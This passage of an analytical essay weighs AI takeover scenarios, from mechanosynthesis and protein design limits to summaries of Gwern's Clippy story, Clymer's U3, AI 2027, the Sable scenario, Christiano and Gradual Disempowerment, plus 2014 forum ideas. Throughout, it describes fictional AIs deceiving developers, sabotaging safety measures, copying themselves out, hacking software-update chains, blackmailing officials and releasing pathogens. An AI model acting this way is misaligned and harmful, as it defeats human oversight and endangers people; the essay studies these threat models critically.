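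This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They drew an X from nine pairs of carbon atoms and extended some pairs into four-atom chains by adding a second pair. The hardest step they reported, completing a second chain beside an existing one, succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts. The structures lasted for days or weeks.

So the 2023 account is out of date on an important point. People can now place carbon atoms where they want them by mechanical force, and can start to build on them. But they did it on silicon rather than diamond, at four degrees above absolute zero, with a new tool for every pair of atoms. A 97% success rate at each step would still give only about a 5% chance of getting 100 placements right in a row, and Drexler's self-copying machine would have up to a billion atoms. A practical system would have to find and repair its mistakes. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin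 and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, describes a first step towards this, the removal of stray silicon atoms that an earlier operation had left on the surface.

### Why not work it all out on a computer?

An AI that could predict every reaction accurately wouldn't need this trial and error. Quantum mechanics provides the equation for such predictions, but the computation needed to solve it exactly grows so fast with the number of electrons that ordinary computers can do it only for very small systems. Chemists use approximations instead, and the more accurate ones usually take much more computing time.

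For one widely trusted method, the cost grows roughly as the seventh power of the size of the system. If *n* is the number of atoms, doubling it gives

(2*n*)⁷ = 2⁷ × *n*⁷ = 128 × *n*⁷

so the calculation takes 128 times as long. Suppose that 10 atoms take an hour. Then 20 atoms take more than five days, 40 take almost two years, and 80 take about 240 years. Faster computers help less than one might expect. A machine a million times faster could handle only about seven times as many atoms in the same hour, or 72 instead of 10. And one calculation covers a single arrangement of the atoms, while a reaction passes through many.

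Density functional theory, the most common of the faster methods, requires computation that grows roughly as the cube of the system's size, so doubling the size requires only about eight times as much. Its errors, however, can be larger than the energy differences that determine how a reaction proceeds.

The experiments in Ottawa show how far calculation can go. When a tool pulls away from bare silicon, either the bond between germanium and carbon breaks, leaving the carbon behind, or another bond does. Blue and colleagues calculated the strength of the germanium-carbon bond as 5.213 electronvolts and that of the new carbon-silicon bond as 5.184, a difference too small to predict the outcome reliably. In the laboratory, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, just over half, and often tore out a silicon atom instead.

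They then replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of that bond to 5.488 electronvolts, and expected the new tool to remove silicon more often. It did so in all 163 attempts. The researchers used theory to find a useful change without trying every element in turn, but they needed the microscope to learn that the first tool was unreliable and the second was reliable. An AI might choose its experiments much better than people do, and so need fewer of them, but it would still need some at every stage where the calculation doesn't clearly favor one outcome.

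### What AlphaFold settled

The best argument against relying on the difficulty of simulation to slow an AI down is that AlphaFold avoided a similar problem. Simulating every movement of a folding protein, atom by atom, takes far too much computation to be practical. AlphaFold 2 instead uses a neural network that learned from examples how a protein's sequence relates to its final shape. A problem that is intractable by brute force can still have regularities that a capable system can learn.

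The examples came from laboratories, though, where researchers had spent several decades measuring the shapes of more than 100,000 proteins and putting them in a public database. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable collection. Its published results number in the hundreds and come largely from one kind of surface. An AI could train on simulations instead, but it would learn their errors and have no way to find out which predictions were wrong.

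AlphaFold also starts from a given sequence, usually one that evolution has already tested. A designer has to find a new sequence that folds as intended and does a useful job once folded. A molecular machine needs several such parts that fit together, move in the right order and use a source of energy, and the predicted shape of one protein shows very little of this.

Design has nevertheless improved quickly. In 2025 Anna Lauko, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington reported designing enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) from scratch that carry out a reaction in several steps. The same year the company Chai Discovery said that about 16% of the antibodies its model had designed stuck to their targets when tested. That was a high rate for completely new antibodies, but most still failed, and the company found out which ones worked by making and testing them.

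Proteins like these are a long way from an assembler that takes instructions through a loudspeaker. If an AI needed ten new parts, and each design had a 16% chance of working, the chance of getting all ten right at the first attempt would be about one in 90 million. A better model would have a higher success rate, and the AI could order many versions of each part. But that would be a research programme, with someone in a laboratory testing the results, rather than a single order sent by email.

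### Diamond, bone and silk

In reply to the 2023 investigation, Yudkowsky said that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now preferred "covalently bonded" bacteria. A covalent bond is a strong link between atoms that share electrons. He thought the older word made people worry about the lack of a known way to build a diamond lattice atom by atom, when his point was that engineers could make something much tougher than living cells. The new phrase isn't much clearer, because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, including those that form the backbone of every protein.

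Yudkowsky explained that he meant the weakest links. A protein chain is strong along its length, but the forces that hold it in its folded shape are much weaker, and he compared them to static cling. He argued that evolution can't easily do better because it works through small changes that each have to be useful immediately, while an engineer can change several parts together. He saw little reason to think that enzymes for making diamond were physically impossible, and suggested that evolution might have missed them because three things had to go right at the same time.

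The blogger bhauth answered him point by point and made the stronger case on the chemistry. To add carbon to diamond, an enzyme would have to control extremely reactive intermediates that it has no good way to stabilise. The hardest part is attaching a carbon atom that already has three fixed neighbours. Bone contains calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them where the body needs them, which isn't possible with diamond. A biochemist who read the exchange suggested some ways enzymes might build diamond, but agreed that it would be very hard.

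Diamond is also weaker in practice than its bonds suggest. A material usually breaks where a crack can spread, and bhauth cited thin diamond films that failed under less tension than good carbon fibre can take. Some spider silk is stronger than steel of the same thickness, so evolution has produced stronger materials than Yudkowsky's comparison implies.

A takeover doesn't require a microbe stronger than silk, though. Ordinary bacteria and viruses kill people with soft proteins, and one reader of the exchange pointed out that tiny machines could eat a forest without first growing taller than the trees. A lethal microbe would, however, do only part of what nanotechnology did in the original story. It could overcome human resistance, but it would not make computer chips or repair a power station, so an AI that used one would still need another way to maintain the infrastructure it runs on.

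### Would a superintelligence need so long?

The physicist's estimate of 60 years assumed that research would proceed at a human pace, and defenders of the scenario objected to that assumption. One asked what a million cooperating superintelligences could do in a few years. He argued that they would produce good ideas far faster than people do, run more simulations and learn more from each experiment. He added that people in 1600 had no idea how to build an aircraft but would have been wrong to conclude that nobody could.

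The physicist replied that someone in 1600 who predicted that aircraft were at least a century away would have been right. More importantly, thinking faster does not speed up the rest of a laboratory's work. Somebody still has to order equipment, clean surfaces and find out what is contaminating the samples. An AI that relies on people for this can go only as fast as they do, and it would have to get robots built before it could replace them. The defender thought that people under expert direction could work much faster than they do now, and that a largely automated laboratory might take a year or two to build.

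Both of them could be right about part of this. Much laboratory time is spent on experiments that turn out to be pointless, and an AI that avoided those could make decades of progress in years. But the defender gave his superintelligences "an obedient human nation of servants". An AI with an obedient nation already has money, factories, an army and protection from interference. It has completed most of a takeover, and nanotechnology can't explain how it did so. The defender accepted that the AI systems might well build their nanotechnology after taking over. That is a reasonable forecast, but Yudkowsky's scenario needs the invention to come before the takeover.

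### One project against the world

Even if an AI built the first working machine, it would then have to outproduce everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any single project could do this, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it in blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts.

Yudkowsky argued that a nanofactory would not need a supply chain. The owner of a modern computer sent back to 1950 could not use it to conquer the world, he wrote, because making more computers takes a whole industry. But a nanofactory could take its material from its surroundings, build its own solar cells and make more nanofactories, so each improvement would speed up the next without anyone else's help. He thought that here too a short lead might be enough.

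Hanson thought people who imagine the future regularly exaggerate how self-sufficient it will be. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, he pointed out that colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to make self-sufficient than colonies in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build them. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay ahead. A factory that made everything would also have to do its own quality control, waste disposal and repairs. Even full automation wouldn't require making everything in one place, since each automated plant could specialise and ship its products to the others. The Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)* quotes him as writing that "there is no general law of increasingly local production".

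Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computers, but his team lost most of its funding within a few years, and other people turned its ideas into products. Hanson concluded that a powerful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

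Yudkowsky thought that an AI would differ from Engelbart's team because it could improve the mind doing the research. But he conceded that a nanotechnology machine might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside, so rivals could catch up before anyone had a machine that could copy itself completely. He also conceded that having such a machine would not provide designs for weapons. He criticised Drexler for assuming that every faulty part would fail immediately, visibly and without damaging anything else. Engineers spend much of their time looking for faults that don't follow this pattern.

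Hanson's argument is stronger against a company than against a hostile AI. A company that makes everything itself will usually lose to cheaper competitors, but an AI planning to attack doesn't have to compete on price. It could accept a slow, wasteful factory as long as nobody noticed it in time. The faults are still a problem, because the longer the AI spends finding them, the more time rivals have to catch up and the more chances people have to notice what it is doing.

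### Possible, but in a week?

The two people who argued over the 2023 investigation agreed more than their tone suggested about whether such machines are possible. Both thought it at least about 95% likely that someone could build a self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium, if the designer could use any material. They disagreed about diamondoid, which the defender thought about 80% likely to work in principle and the physicist no more than 10%. The results from Ottawa should raise the physicist's figure a little, because the tools can now reliably leave carbon behind, the step where early simulations ran into trouble. The results don't show that a machine could do the same work on diamond, at a useful speed, while building a copy of itself.

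Inventing molecular nanotechnology in a week is much less plausible. The AI would have to get the proteins, the first crude machine and the change from soft to stiff materials right with almost no feedback. AlphaFold learned from decades of measurements, protein designers still make many versions and keep the few that work, and the researchers in Ottawa found out how often their tools failed by using them hundreds of times. Still, nothing in chemistry proves that it can't be done in a week. An AI with a large laboratory and several years might succeed where the Ottawa researchers have only begun, but it would first have to get the laboratory and then keep it running all that time without anyone stopping the work.

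## What do scenarios written since language models put in its place?

Yudkowsky's scenario lasts a week. If a takeover lasts several years instead, people can switch the AI off during that time, and the AI depends on them to run the power stations. Since large language models appeared, most writers have therefore given the AI more ordinary ways to survive and grow. It steals money, forges documents, gives excellent advice and manages factories. Four of these stories end in an attack on humanity. In two other accounts, which read more like arguments than stories, people hand over control bit by bit, and nobody has to plan an attack.

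### Clippy's week

The earliest of the four is *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It describes a sudden takeover that requires only the kinds of neural network and training researchers already knew about. It is full of jokes but comes with a serious list of research papers.

In one fictional takeover scenario, an AI gets part of its motive from earlier takeover stories. A researcher at a technology company trains the program, HQU, on games, live websites and an enormous amount of text. One old web page is about Clippy, an imaginary AI that pretends to be safe until it can seize power and make paperclips. HQU is good at playing any character it reads about, and Clippy's situation looks a lot like its own. At first it puts the probability that it is Clippy at about 0.001%. Then it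 works out that an AI in control of its own computers could give itself unlimited reward, which makes even that tiny chance worth acting on. Each time it does something Clippy would do, it becomes more confident that it is Clippy.

HQU has internet access because its makers want it to practise on real websites. It breaks into a badly written one and copies itself to a computer outside the company. The researcher is asleep, but HQU, which now calls itself Clippy, has to guess whether anyone noticed. There is only one copy outside, and hiding for years would be fatal if somebody is already looking for it, so Clippy decides to move fast.

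Clippy next gets money by exploiting a flaw in a new cryptocurrency to sell coins that should not exist. It considers earning money honestly, as a contractor or on the stock market, but rejects this as too slow, which was also Yudkowsky's objection in 2008. It spends several hundred million dollars on rented computing power, at $50 million an hour. When a cloud company wants to speak to its new customer, Clippy joins the video call with a generated face. A flaw in a widely used operating system then gives it about a billion devices to run on, so people can't stop it by switching off any one of them.

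Clippy's persuasion is mostly harassment. It impersonates security researchers online so that their employers fire them, blackmails people with the contents of their phones, and builds imitations of presidents to find out which message would fool the real ones. A copy that writes one reply per second can keep 3,600 people arguing by answering each of them once an hour. Clippy needs these people to be too distracted, discredited or angry with one another to organise a defence, but it doesn't need them to agree with it.

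One opponent, a much larger AI run by a government laboratory, does understand what is happening. It was built so that humans can check every stage of its reasoning, and it tells its overseers to shut everything down. They don't have the authority, so they run it again to make sure. During the second run, hijacked drones and a fire put it out of action. Later the authorities cut off large parts of the internet, but too many networks keep running and the shutdown causes a worldwide recession.

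By the second Friday, Clippy has used the captured devices to train a far larger version of itself, which is better than people at most things. Molecular machines then return for a single paragraph. Gwern says thermodynamics and chemistry rule out one tiny machine that can take any molecule apart, and describes instead an "ecosystem" of simpler nanomachines, loosely modelled on living cells, that spread, feed and copy themselves. They turn people into gray goo. Within a month "the remaining ICBMs launch", apparently to carry Clippy's machines to the stars. The word "remaining" suggests that other nuclear missiles had already been launched.

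Gwern doesn't explain how Clippy, an AI spread across stolen phones and servers, built the first nanomachine, or who physically made its new computer hardware. Clippy uses hacking and theft to gain a foothold and resources, and manipulation to delay the human response. The story still depends on nanotechnology for physical work and upkeep, as Yudkowsky's did.

### A war and a plague

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), the AI has more time and more help. A company trains a system called U3 partly by having it improve itself. Some people worry about its goals, and nobody can follow its internal reasoning, but its makers carry on because they are competing with other companies and countries. U3 pretends to cooperate while secretly taking control of the company's computers and sabotaging the safety measures. It also sends copies of itself to rival countries and to networks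 that no government controls, so it can survive even if its makers discover what it has done.

U3's most important act of persuasion is fabricating secret intelligence that leads the major powers into a conventional war with one another. The war occupies the armies that might have acted against U3. Deceiving governments this way is easier than talking a committed gatekeeper into opening a box, because governments at odds with each other already half expect the worst and a forged report only has to confirm it.

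U3 next releases engineered pathogens that spread quickly and cause societies to collapse. Some are "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Immune systems might fail to recognise these microbes. The collapse would also stop the power stations and chip factories that U3 had been using, so it has prepared hidden industrial bases, which people it has recruited help to run. From these bases it outgrows what is left of human governments, and it finally confines the few survivors to places that it manages.

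In this story, the hidden bases must keep computers running and expand faster than any surviving state can recover. They don't need to match the old world economy, because the pandemic has wrecked it. U3 must also build them while intelligence agencies, tax inspectors and curious neighbours could still discover them.

### An AI that lobbies

In *AI 2027*, the takeover lasts more than two years and is mostly legal. The ending in which humanity loses begins when a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, a system that the company's safety team suspects of sabotage. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims rather than the company's. Neither system has to escape or steal anything. Agent-4 already runs the company's computer security, so it is well placed to hide what it does.

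In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to it for hours every day, and losing access would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. It gives excellent advice that leans slightly in its own favour. It trades small favours between politicians, and it might blackmail a stubborn official if it is very sure of not being caught. *AI 2027* says it deliberately avoids assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and claims the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

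That claim is surprising but reasonable for this plot, because Agent-5 mostly asks for things that people already want. The company's leaders want to stay ahead, officials are afraid of losing to China, and Agent-5 can give them better weapons and faster growth. An AI that had to persuade the same people to stop would need to be much more persuasive than a typical lobbyist.

In 2028, Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the leading Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and most regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who lost their jobs elsewhere come to work there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs each of them through a phone or smart glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots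 a month.

The two AIs have meanwhile agreed to help each other. In 2029 America and China sign a peace treaty under which a joint system replaces both AIs. The new system is supposed to serve both nations, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and it has no rival. Most people live on a generous state income, and some leaders and managers still pretend to be in charge.

By 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. The joint system gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and after about three months it decides that the people are in the way. It secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers the weapons all at once. Drones hunt down the survivors. The robots no longer need human workers, and they go on to spread through the solar system.

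Scott Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027 to make it more readable, saw some hope in the order in which dangerous abilities might arrive. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argued that AI would master hacking before it mastered making biological weapons. Hacking would raise hard questions about AI security for governments, so they might have some regulations in place by the time AI mastered biological weapons. In the scenario, governments do tighten their control, but partly to win the race, and they leave the AI in charge of more and more.

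### Sable

Yudkowsky himself now tells a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its three-chapter scenario, a company named Galvanic sets an AI called Sable to work on a large collection of mathematics problems. Sable escapes and expands its reach through the world's badly secured computers, and eventually there is a global pandemic.

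The channel AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video had to simplify some of the plot, including the pandemic, which comes in several waves in the book. The video's Sable was also meant to resemble current AI systems more closely. The book's Sable, for example, can reason in raw numbers instead of words, which the leading models of the time did not do but might plausibly do within a few years. Such an AI is harder to catch because its developers can't simply read its plans.

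On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among those they considered plausible. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable might then have become superintelligent at once, and the story could have jumped from the opening of its first chapter to the events of its last. They thought this entirely plausible, and compared it to the morning in 1945 when the world learned that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan. But they said such a jump would have made the story less believable as fiction.

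They also wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. Sable's slower methods therefore fill a gap that they think might not exist. Alexander noted in his Astral Codex Ten review that the book offers the story as an example and admits that nobody can know the details. A flaw in the plan would therefore not refute the main argument, as with the 2008 scenario.

*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, also on the book's website, considers a world that has secured the internet and the laboratories that make DNA to order. It argues that a superintelligence would find another way to affect the world, perhaps by starting its own religion, or by buying robots and having them build a secret laboratory. It also argues that any channel a superintelligence can use to do good can be used to do harm.

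That may be true of any channel, but channels differ in how much harm they allow and how quickly. Founding a religion takes longer than placing an order, and its members would talk about it with their families. A locked laboratory would be worth having even if the AI could still carry out its plan, because it would lengthen the period in which people can stop it.

### Losing control without an attack

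Before any of these stories appeared, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a brilliant, malicious AI taking its makers by surprise was probably the wrong scenario. The paper begins by arguing that machine learning greatly improves the search for whatever people can measure quickly, but does much less for goals they can't. For example, a political campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the one that works, but no such experiment will tell Bob whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants.

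Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure. A police force that has to reduce complaints can prevent crime or discourage people from complaining, and a powerful AI that tried everything would discover the second method too. Investors might have advisers who make them feel influential while their money changes nothing. At first people would notice such failures and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to correct them, and that AI would also be working towards something easy to measure.

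In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people might not know when to object, because for a while they really would be getting richer and much of what was going wrong would look like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that tried to stop would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

The other half of his account concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system seeking influence would try to score well so that its makers gave it more responsibility. It would try to pass any test they added for good behaviour for the same reason. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He mentioned one reason for hope. Because training changes a system gradually, it might learn roughly the right goals before it was capable enough to benefit from faking them.

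If such systems did become common, they would at first seem useful and harmless, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company ran off with the money, but people might handle the small failures so well that they never got a serious warning. Eventually society would depend on these systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. Christiano expected the breakdown to begin during another crisis, such as a war or a major cyberattack. A few systems would fail and disrupt others, and the influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain by controlling the aftermath than by behaving well. People couldn't easily switch off the machines, because they would need them to restore order. People could also lose control quietly, with generals discovering it when their orders have no effect.

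Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever seeks power. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and partly, less obviously, because these institutions can't work without them. For example, anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all need an income, and those workers can buy things themselves because somebody needs their work. By the paper's rough figures for the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for more than a century.

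Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, people may have no other work to move to, and workers will no longer receive most of the income. Companies will also have a reason to let AI make decisions, because a firm that waits for a human to approve everything will be slower than its competitors.

A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose that two firms start out the same size, and that the one run by AI grows 5% a year relative to the other. After 20 years the ratio between them is

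1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

so the firm run by people has gone from half of their combined business to about 27%. Its managers can see this coming, and most will hand over the decisions before it happens. None of them has to want a world run by AI.

Other pressures also favor replacing human workers with AI. A company can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computers, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes on wages and follow safety rules for workers, but few equivalent taxes or rules apply to AI. People also stop learning a skill when they expect it to become worthless, so fewer humans can do the job even before an AI can do it well.

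Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share fell from 100% to 20%, they would have twice as much as before, and most would probably feel things were going well. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. Absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction without anyone planning it.

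People would struggle to regain control because every means of doing so would have weakened. A strike has no effect if machines can do the work. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI gives it better ways to influence them. If voters try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, the companies that gain from replacing them can spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion. Cruel governments in the past still needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, which limited how badly they could treat everyone. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that making each AI do what its developer intends would not be enough, since the harm would come from competition between the systems.

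People can still have power without doing useful work. Pensioners vote, and shareholders own factories they have never visited. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership or a state income could keep people rich for a long time, but they doubt whether institutions that no longer need people would go on honouring those arrangements. Oil states offer a rough comparison. Several governments funded by oil rather than taxes give their citizens little say, but Norway had a firm democracy before it found oil, and kept it. Institutions can apparently outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run it.

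This counts as an AI takeover only if two conditions hold. First, AI must keep improving until it replaces people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while people still had to do a tenth of the essential work, those people could go on strike. Second, AI systems, rather than their owners, must end up making the decisions. If a few owners stayed in charge, most of humanity would have lost control to other humans.

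### A plague and a factory

The table compares all six accounts with the protein scenario of 2008.

| Scenario | What persuasion, hacking and money achieve | Who does the physical work and upkeep | What disables people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's protein scenario, 2008 | The AI orders material and finds one person to mix it | That person, then molecular machines | Molecular machines |
| Gwern, 2022 | It steals money, captures about a billion devices and sets people against one another | Hijacked drones, then nanomachines | Online chaos, then nanomachines and perhaps nuclear war |
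| Clymer, 2025 | It controls its maker's computers and starts a war with forged intelligence | Hidden industrial bases and recruited people | War, then engineered pathogens |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | It wins officials' trust and attracts huge investment | People whom the AI directs, then robots | Dependence on the AI, then biological weapons and drones |
| Sable, 2025 | It escapes and exploits weak computer security | Laboratories that make DNA, or robots if those are closed | A pandemic in several waves |
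| Christiano, 2019 | AI systems become useful, then manipulate people | The existing economy, increasingly automated | Reliance on AI, and perhaps a chain of failures |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | AI outcompetes workers and managers | The existing economy, increasingly automated | Loss of economic and political bargaining power |

In scenarios from 2025, pathogens and industry together do what nanotechnology did in earlier ones. An engineered pathogen kills people and, like Drexler's machines, copies itself. In *AI 2027* it infects people first and kills them later, as the diamondoid bacteria do in *AGI Ruin*. A writer who uses a pathogen doesn't have to defend a new branch of chemistry, since everyone knows that diseases exist. But a disease is unlikely to reach every bunker and submarine, so *AI 2027* adds drones, and Clymer's AI rounds up the survivors.

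Robots and factories do the building and upkeep, far more slowly than Drexler's imagined machine would. *AI 2027* expects that a fully robotic economy would at first double in about a year, an estimate based partly on car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. At that rate, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take ten years, while Drexler's machine would need less than three hours. Growth in the scenario is faster than that because the zones also trade with the human economy and the robots keep improving. Even so, Agent-5 has to stay on good terms with the people around it for years.

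The AI must also decide whether to finish the factories before it releases the disease. In *AI 2027* it waits, which is safer for its machines but gives people more time to discover what it is planning. Clymer's AI releases the disease earlier and has to rebuild from a few hidden bases with human help. In the gradual accounts, this choice doesn't arise, because companies build the automated factories for their own reasons and nobody needs to release a disease.

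Something much like nanotechnology could still appear at the end of these scenarios. *AI 2027* suggests that a robot economy might eventually look like a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The AI would develop it after years of research, in factories it already controlled.

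## Why did the stories change, and does changing them weaken the argument?

A critic could say that writers replaced nanotechnology with hacking and persuasion because the chemistry looked doubtful, but kept the same ending. Whether that is fair depends partly on why they made the change. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different about when the change came and who made it.

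| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Capability: language models became good at words and code before machines became good with their hands | Persuasion and hacking enter the stories only after language models improve, and robots return if robots improve |
| Credibility: nanotechnology came to look less likely | Writers drop it after technical criticism or missed forecasts, and people who know the science drop it first |
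| Audience: writers wanted stories that outsiders would accept | Writers tell outsiders a different story without changing their own beliefs, and some of them admit it |
| Gradual progress: many people came to expect steady improvement in AI instead of one leap | Takeovers last longer and involve many AI systems, while anyone who still expects a leap goes on writing fast ones |

The capability explanation depends on what language models do well and badly compared with people. They could write a good letter or a working program long before robots became dependable at ordinary housework.

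Nobody seems to have systematically counted takeover scenarios by year and method, so the evidence for a trend comes from selected texts, and a different selection might show a weaker trend. A few documents with known dates can still help rule out proposed causes that came after the change.

### An objection from materials science

In 2013, someone who worked in materials science asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, why they relied so much on nanotechnology. In the post's title, *For FAI*, "FAI" stands for "friendly AI", then a common term for AI whose goals suit people. The writer doubted that cleverness alone could turn a few bottles from a chemical supplier into a machine that builds anything, and said it seemed like trying to make Lego models by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded.

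The writer was at least as worried about the audience, and the nanotechnology made them nervous about showing this literature to colleagues. If nanotechnology had come up first, the writer would have dismissed the whole subject as soft science fiction. It also seemed unnecessary, since an AI could take control the way human leaders do, by manipulating people, rigging elections and making friends, but with a little more skill and determination.

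One reader replied that nanotechnology was only ever an example. This reader took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would invent a powerful technology or use an existing one in a new way, and thought there were a dozen candidates. Another reader complained that Drexler's forecasts from the 1980s had failed. Drexler had suggested that medicine might overtake ageing within the lifetime of people then in their twenties. This reader had been 27 when Drexler's book came out and was about to turn 54.

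### MIRI asks for other routes

The institute where Yudkowsky had written the protein story, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point more politely in 2014. Its post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, also on LessWrong, asked how an AI could get from being an "ethereal resident of a computer somewhere" to commanding a lot of physical resources. The post repeated the protein story, then asked what an AI might do if it had no solution to protein folding and no laboratory to write to.

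MIRI said it was asking because knowing the possible routes would help people prepare, and because concrete, plausible pictures of doom would probably motivate them more than abstract arguments. It especially wanted ideas plausible with technology "normal scientists would expect in the next 15 years" (by 2029), and said it would appreciate limited use of advanced nanotechnology. It did not say that nanotechnology was impossible or that its own researchers had stopped believing in it. This is close to what the audience explanation predicts.

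The replies contain many of the ideas that later scenarios developed. One reader thought the most likely route was a chain of computer break-ins. The AI would start by trying a published security flaw on as many machines as possible. It would search each captured machine for passwords and for the digital keys that software companies use to prove an update is genuine. Eventually it would capture a programmer's computer at a large company, and could then send its own code to every customer as an official update. It would use the captured machines to think, to suppress news of its existence and to operate factory robots.

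Another reader objected that the kind of control an AI gains matters, because breaking a machine from a distance is much easier than making it do useful work. Stuxnet, a hostile program, had reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but whoever sent it could not have used it to run the country's nuclear programme and build weapons.

Another reader suggested that an AI could work through a legitimate business and imagined, for fun, that Google's founders had found an AI that invented both their search engine and their business model. The reader argued that this plan would take years, but an AI that expected to be destroyed if discovered would prefer a slow, safe plan to a quick gamble, and might make itself invaluable before anyone understood what it was. A sceptic replied that competition law would limit the company, and that an AI acting as chief executive could negotiate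 a merger but could not order its scientists to make nerve gas. The two then argued about Google's share of the world's computing power; the sceptic estimated that it owned perhaps 2 to 4% of servers.

Other readers proposed that an AI could blackmail humanity with hidden pathogens, or pose as thousands of people who ran blogs, took freelance work and invested in useful companies. One imagined an AI that gives excellent advice to anyone who asks. People who follow the advice become more powerful than people who don't, until the AI in effect runs the world. *AI 2027*, published eleven years later, describes an AI called Agent-5 that gains much of its power in the same way.

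Some readers disliked the exercise. One said that MIRI was asking for scary stories, and that a proper analysis would begin with a couple of pages on the available technology, the AI's need for energy and hardware, and its motives. A cleverer objection was a parody set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human can compete, so it does the sums for every large company and takes over the world. In reality, machines did take over the arithmetic, but everyone could buy one. The parody exposes a common flaw in takeover stories, which give the AI future technology but assume that nobody else will have it.

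In 2014 no program could hold a sensible conversation for long, so language models can't have inspired these ideas. But these replies were sketches, and later writers developed similar ideas at much greater length. The capability explanation may still account for why they did.

### Hacking without a superintelligence

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier started from the weaknesses of human institutions. He set aside AI that thinks like a person, which he thought was probably decades from practical use, and said his scenarios required neither far-future technology nor evil intent.

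Schneier defines a hack as a clever way of using a system that follows the system's rules but defeats their purpose, so people can hack a tax code as well as a computer. American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes in 2017 by moving profits between Irish and Dutch subsidiaries and using similar tricks, according to estimates he cites. He expected AI to find such loopholes faster and on a larger scale than people can, while legislatures would still have to fix them. A typo in a hurried 2017 US tax law gave some bereaved military families surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more, and almost four years later Congress still hadn't corrected it.

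He also included social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or help. It exploits trust more than any flaw in a computer, and people trust machines surprisingly easily. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, researchers had a robot guide 26 people through a building badly on purpose. Moments later, in a staged emergency, all 26 still followed its directions. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no clear exit, most of them obeyed.

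In Schneier's examples, people could remain in charge of every system, so he was not describing a takeover. But his essay suggests a cause that the four explanations leave out, which is that the targets changed as well as the attackers. Finance, tax and elections now run on computers, so software can reach them directly, however well or badly it uses language. Someone who answered MIRI's request had noticed this too, and wrote that over about ten years it had come to seem much more likely that an intruder could take over a very large number of machines undetected.

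### What researchers expected in 2020

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 answered. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had been responsible.

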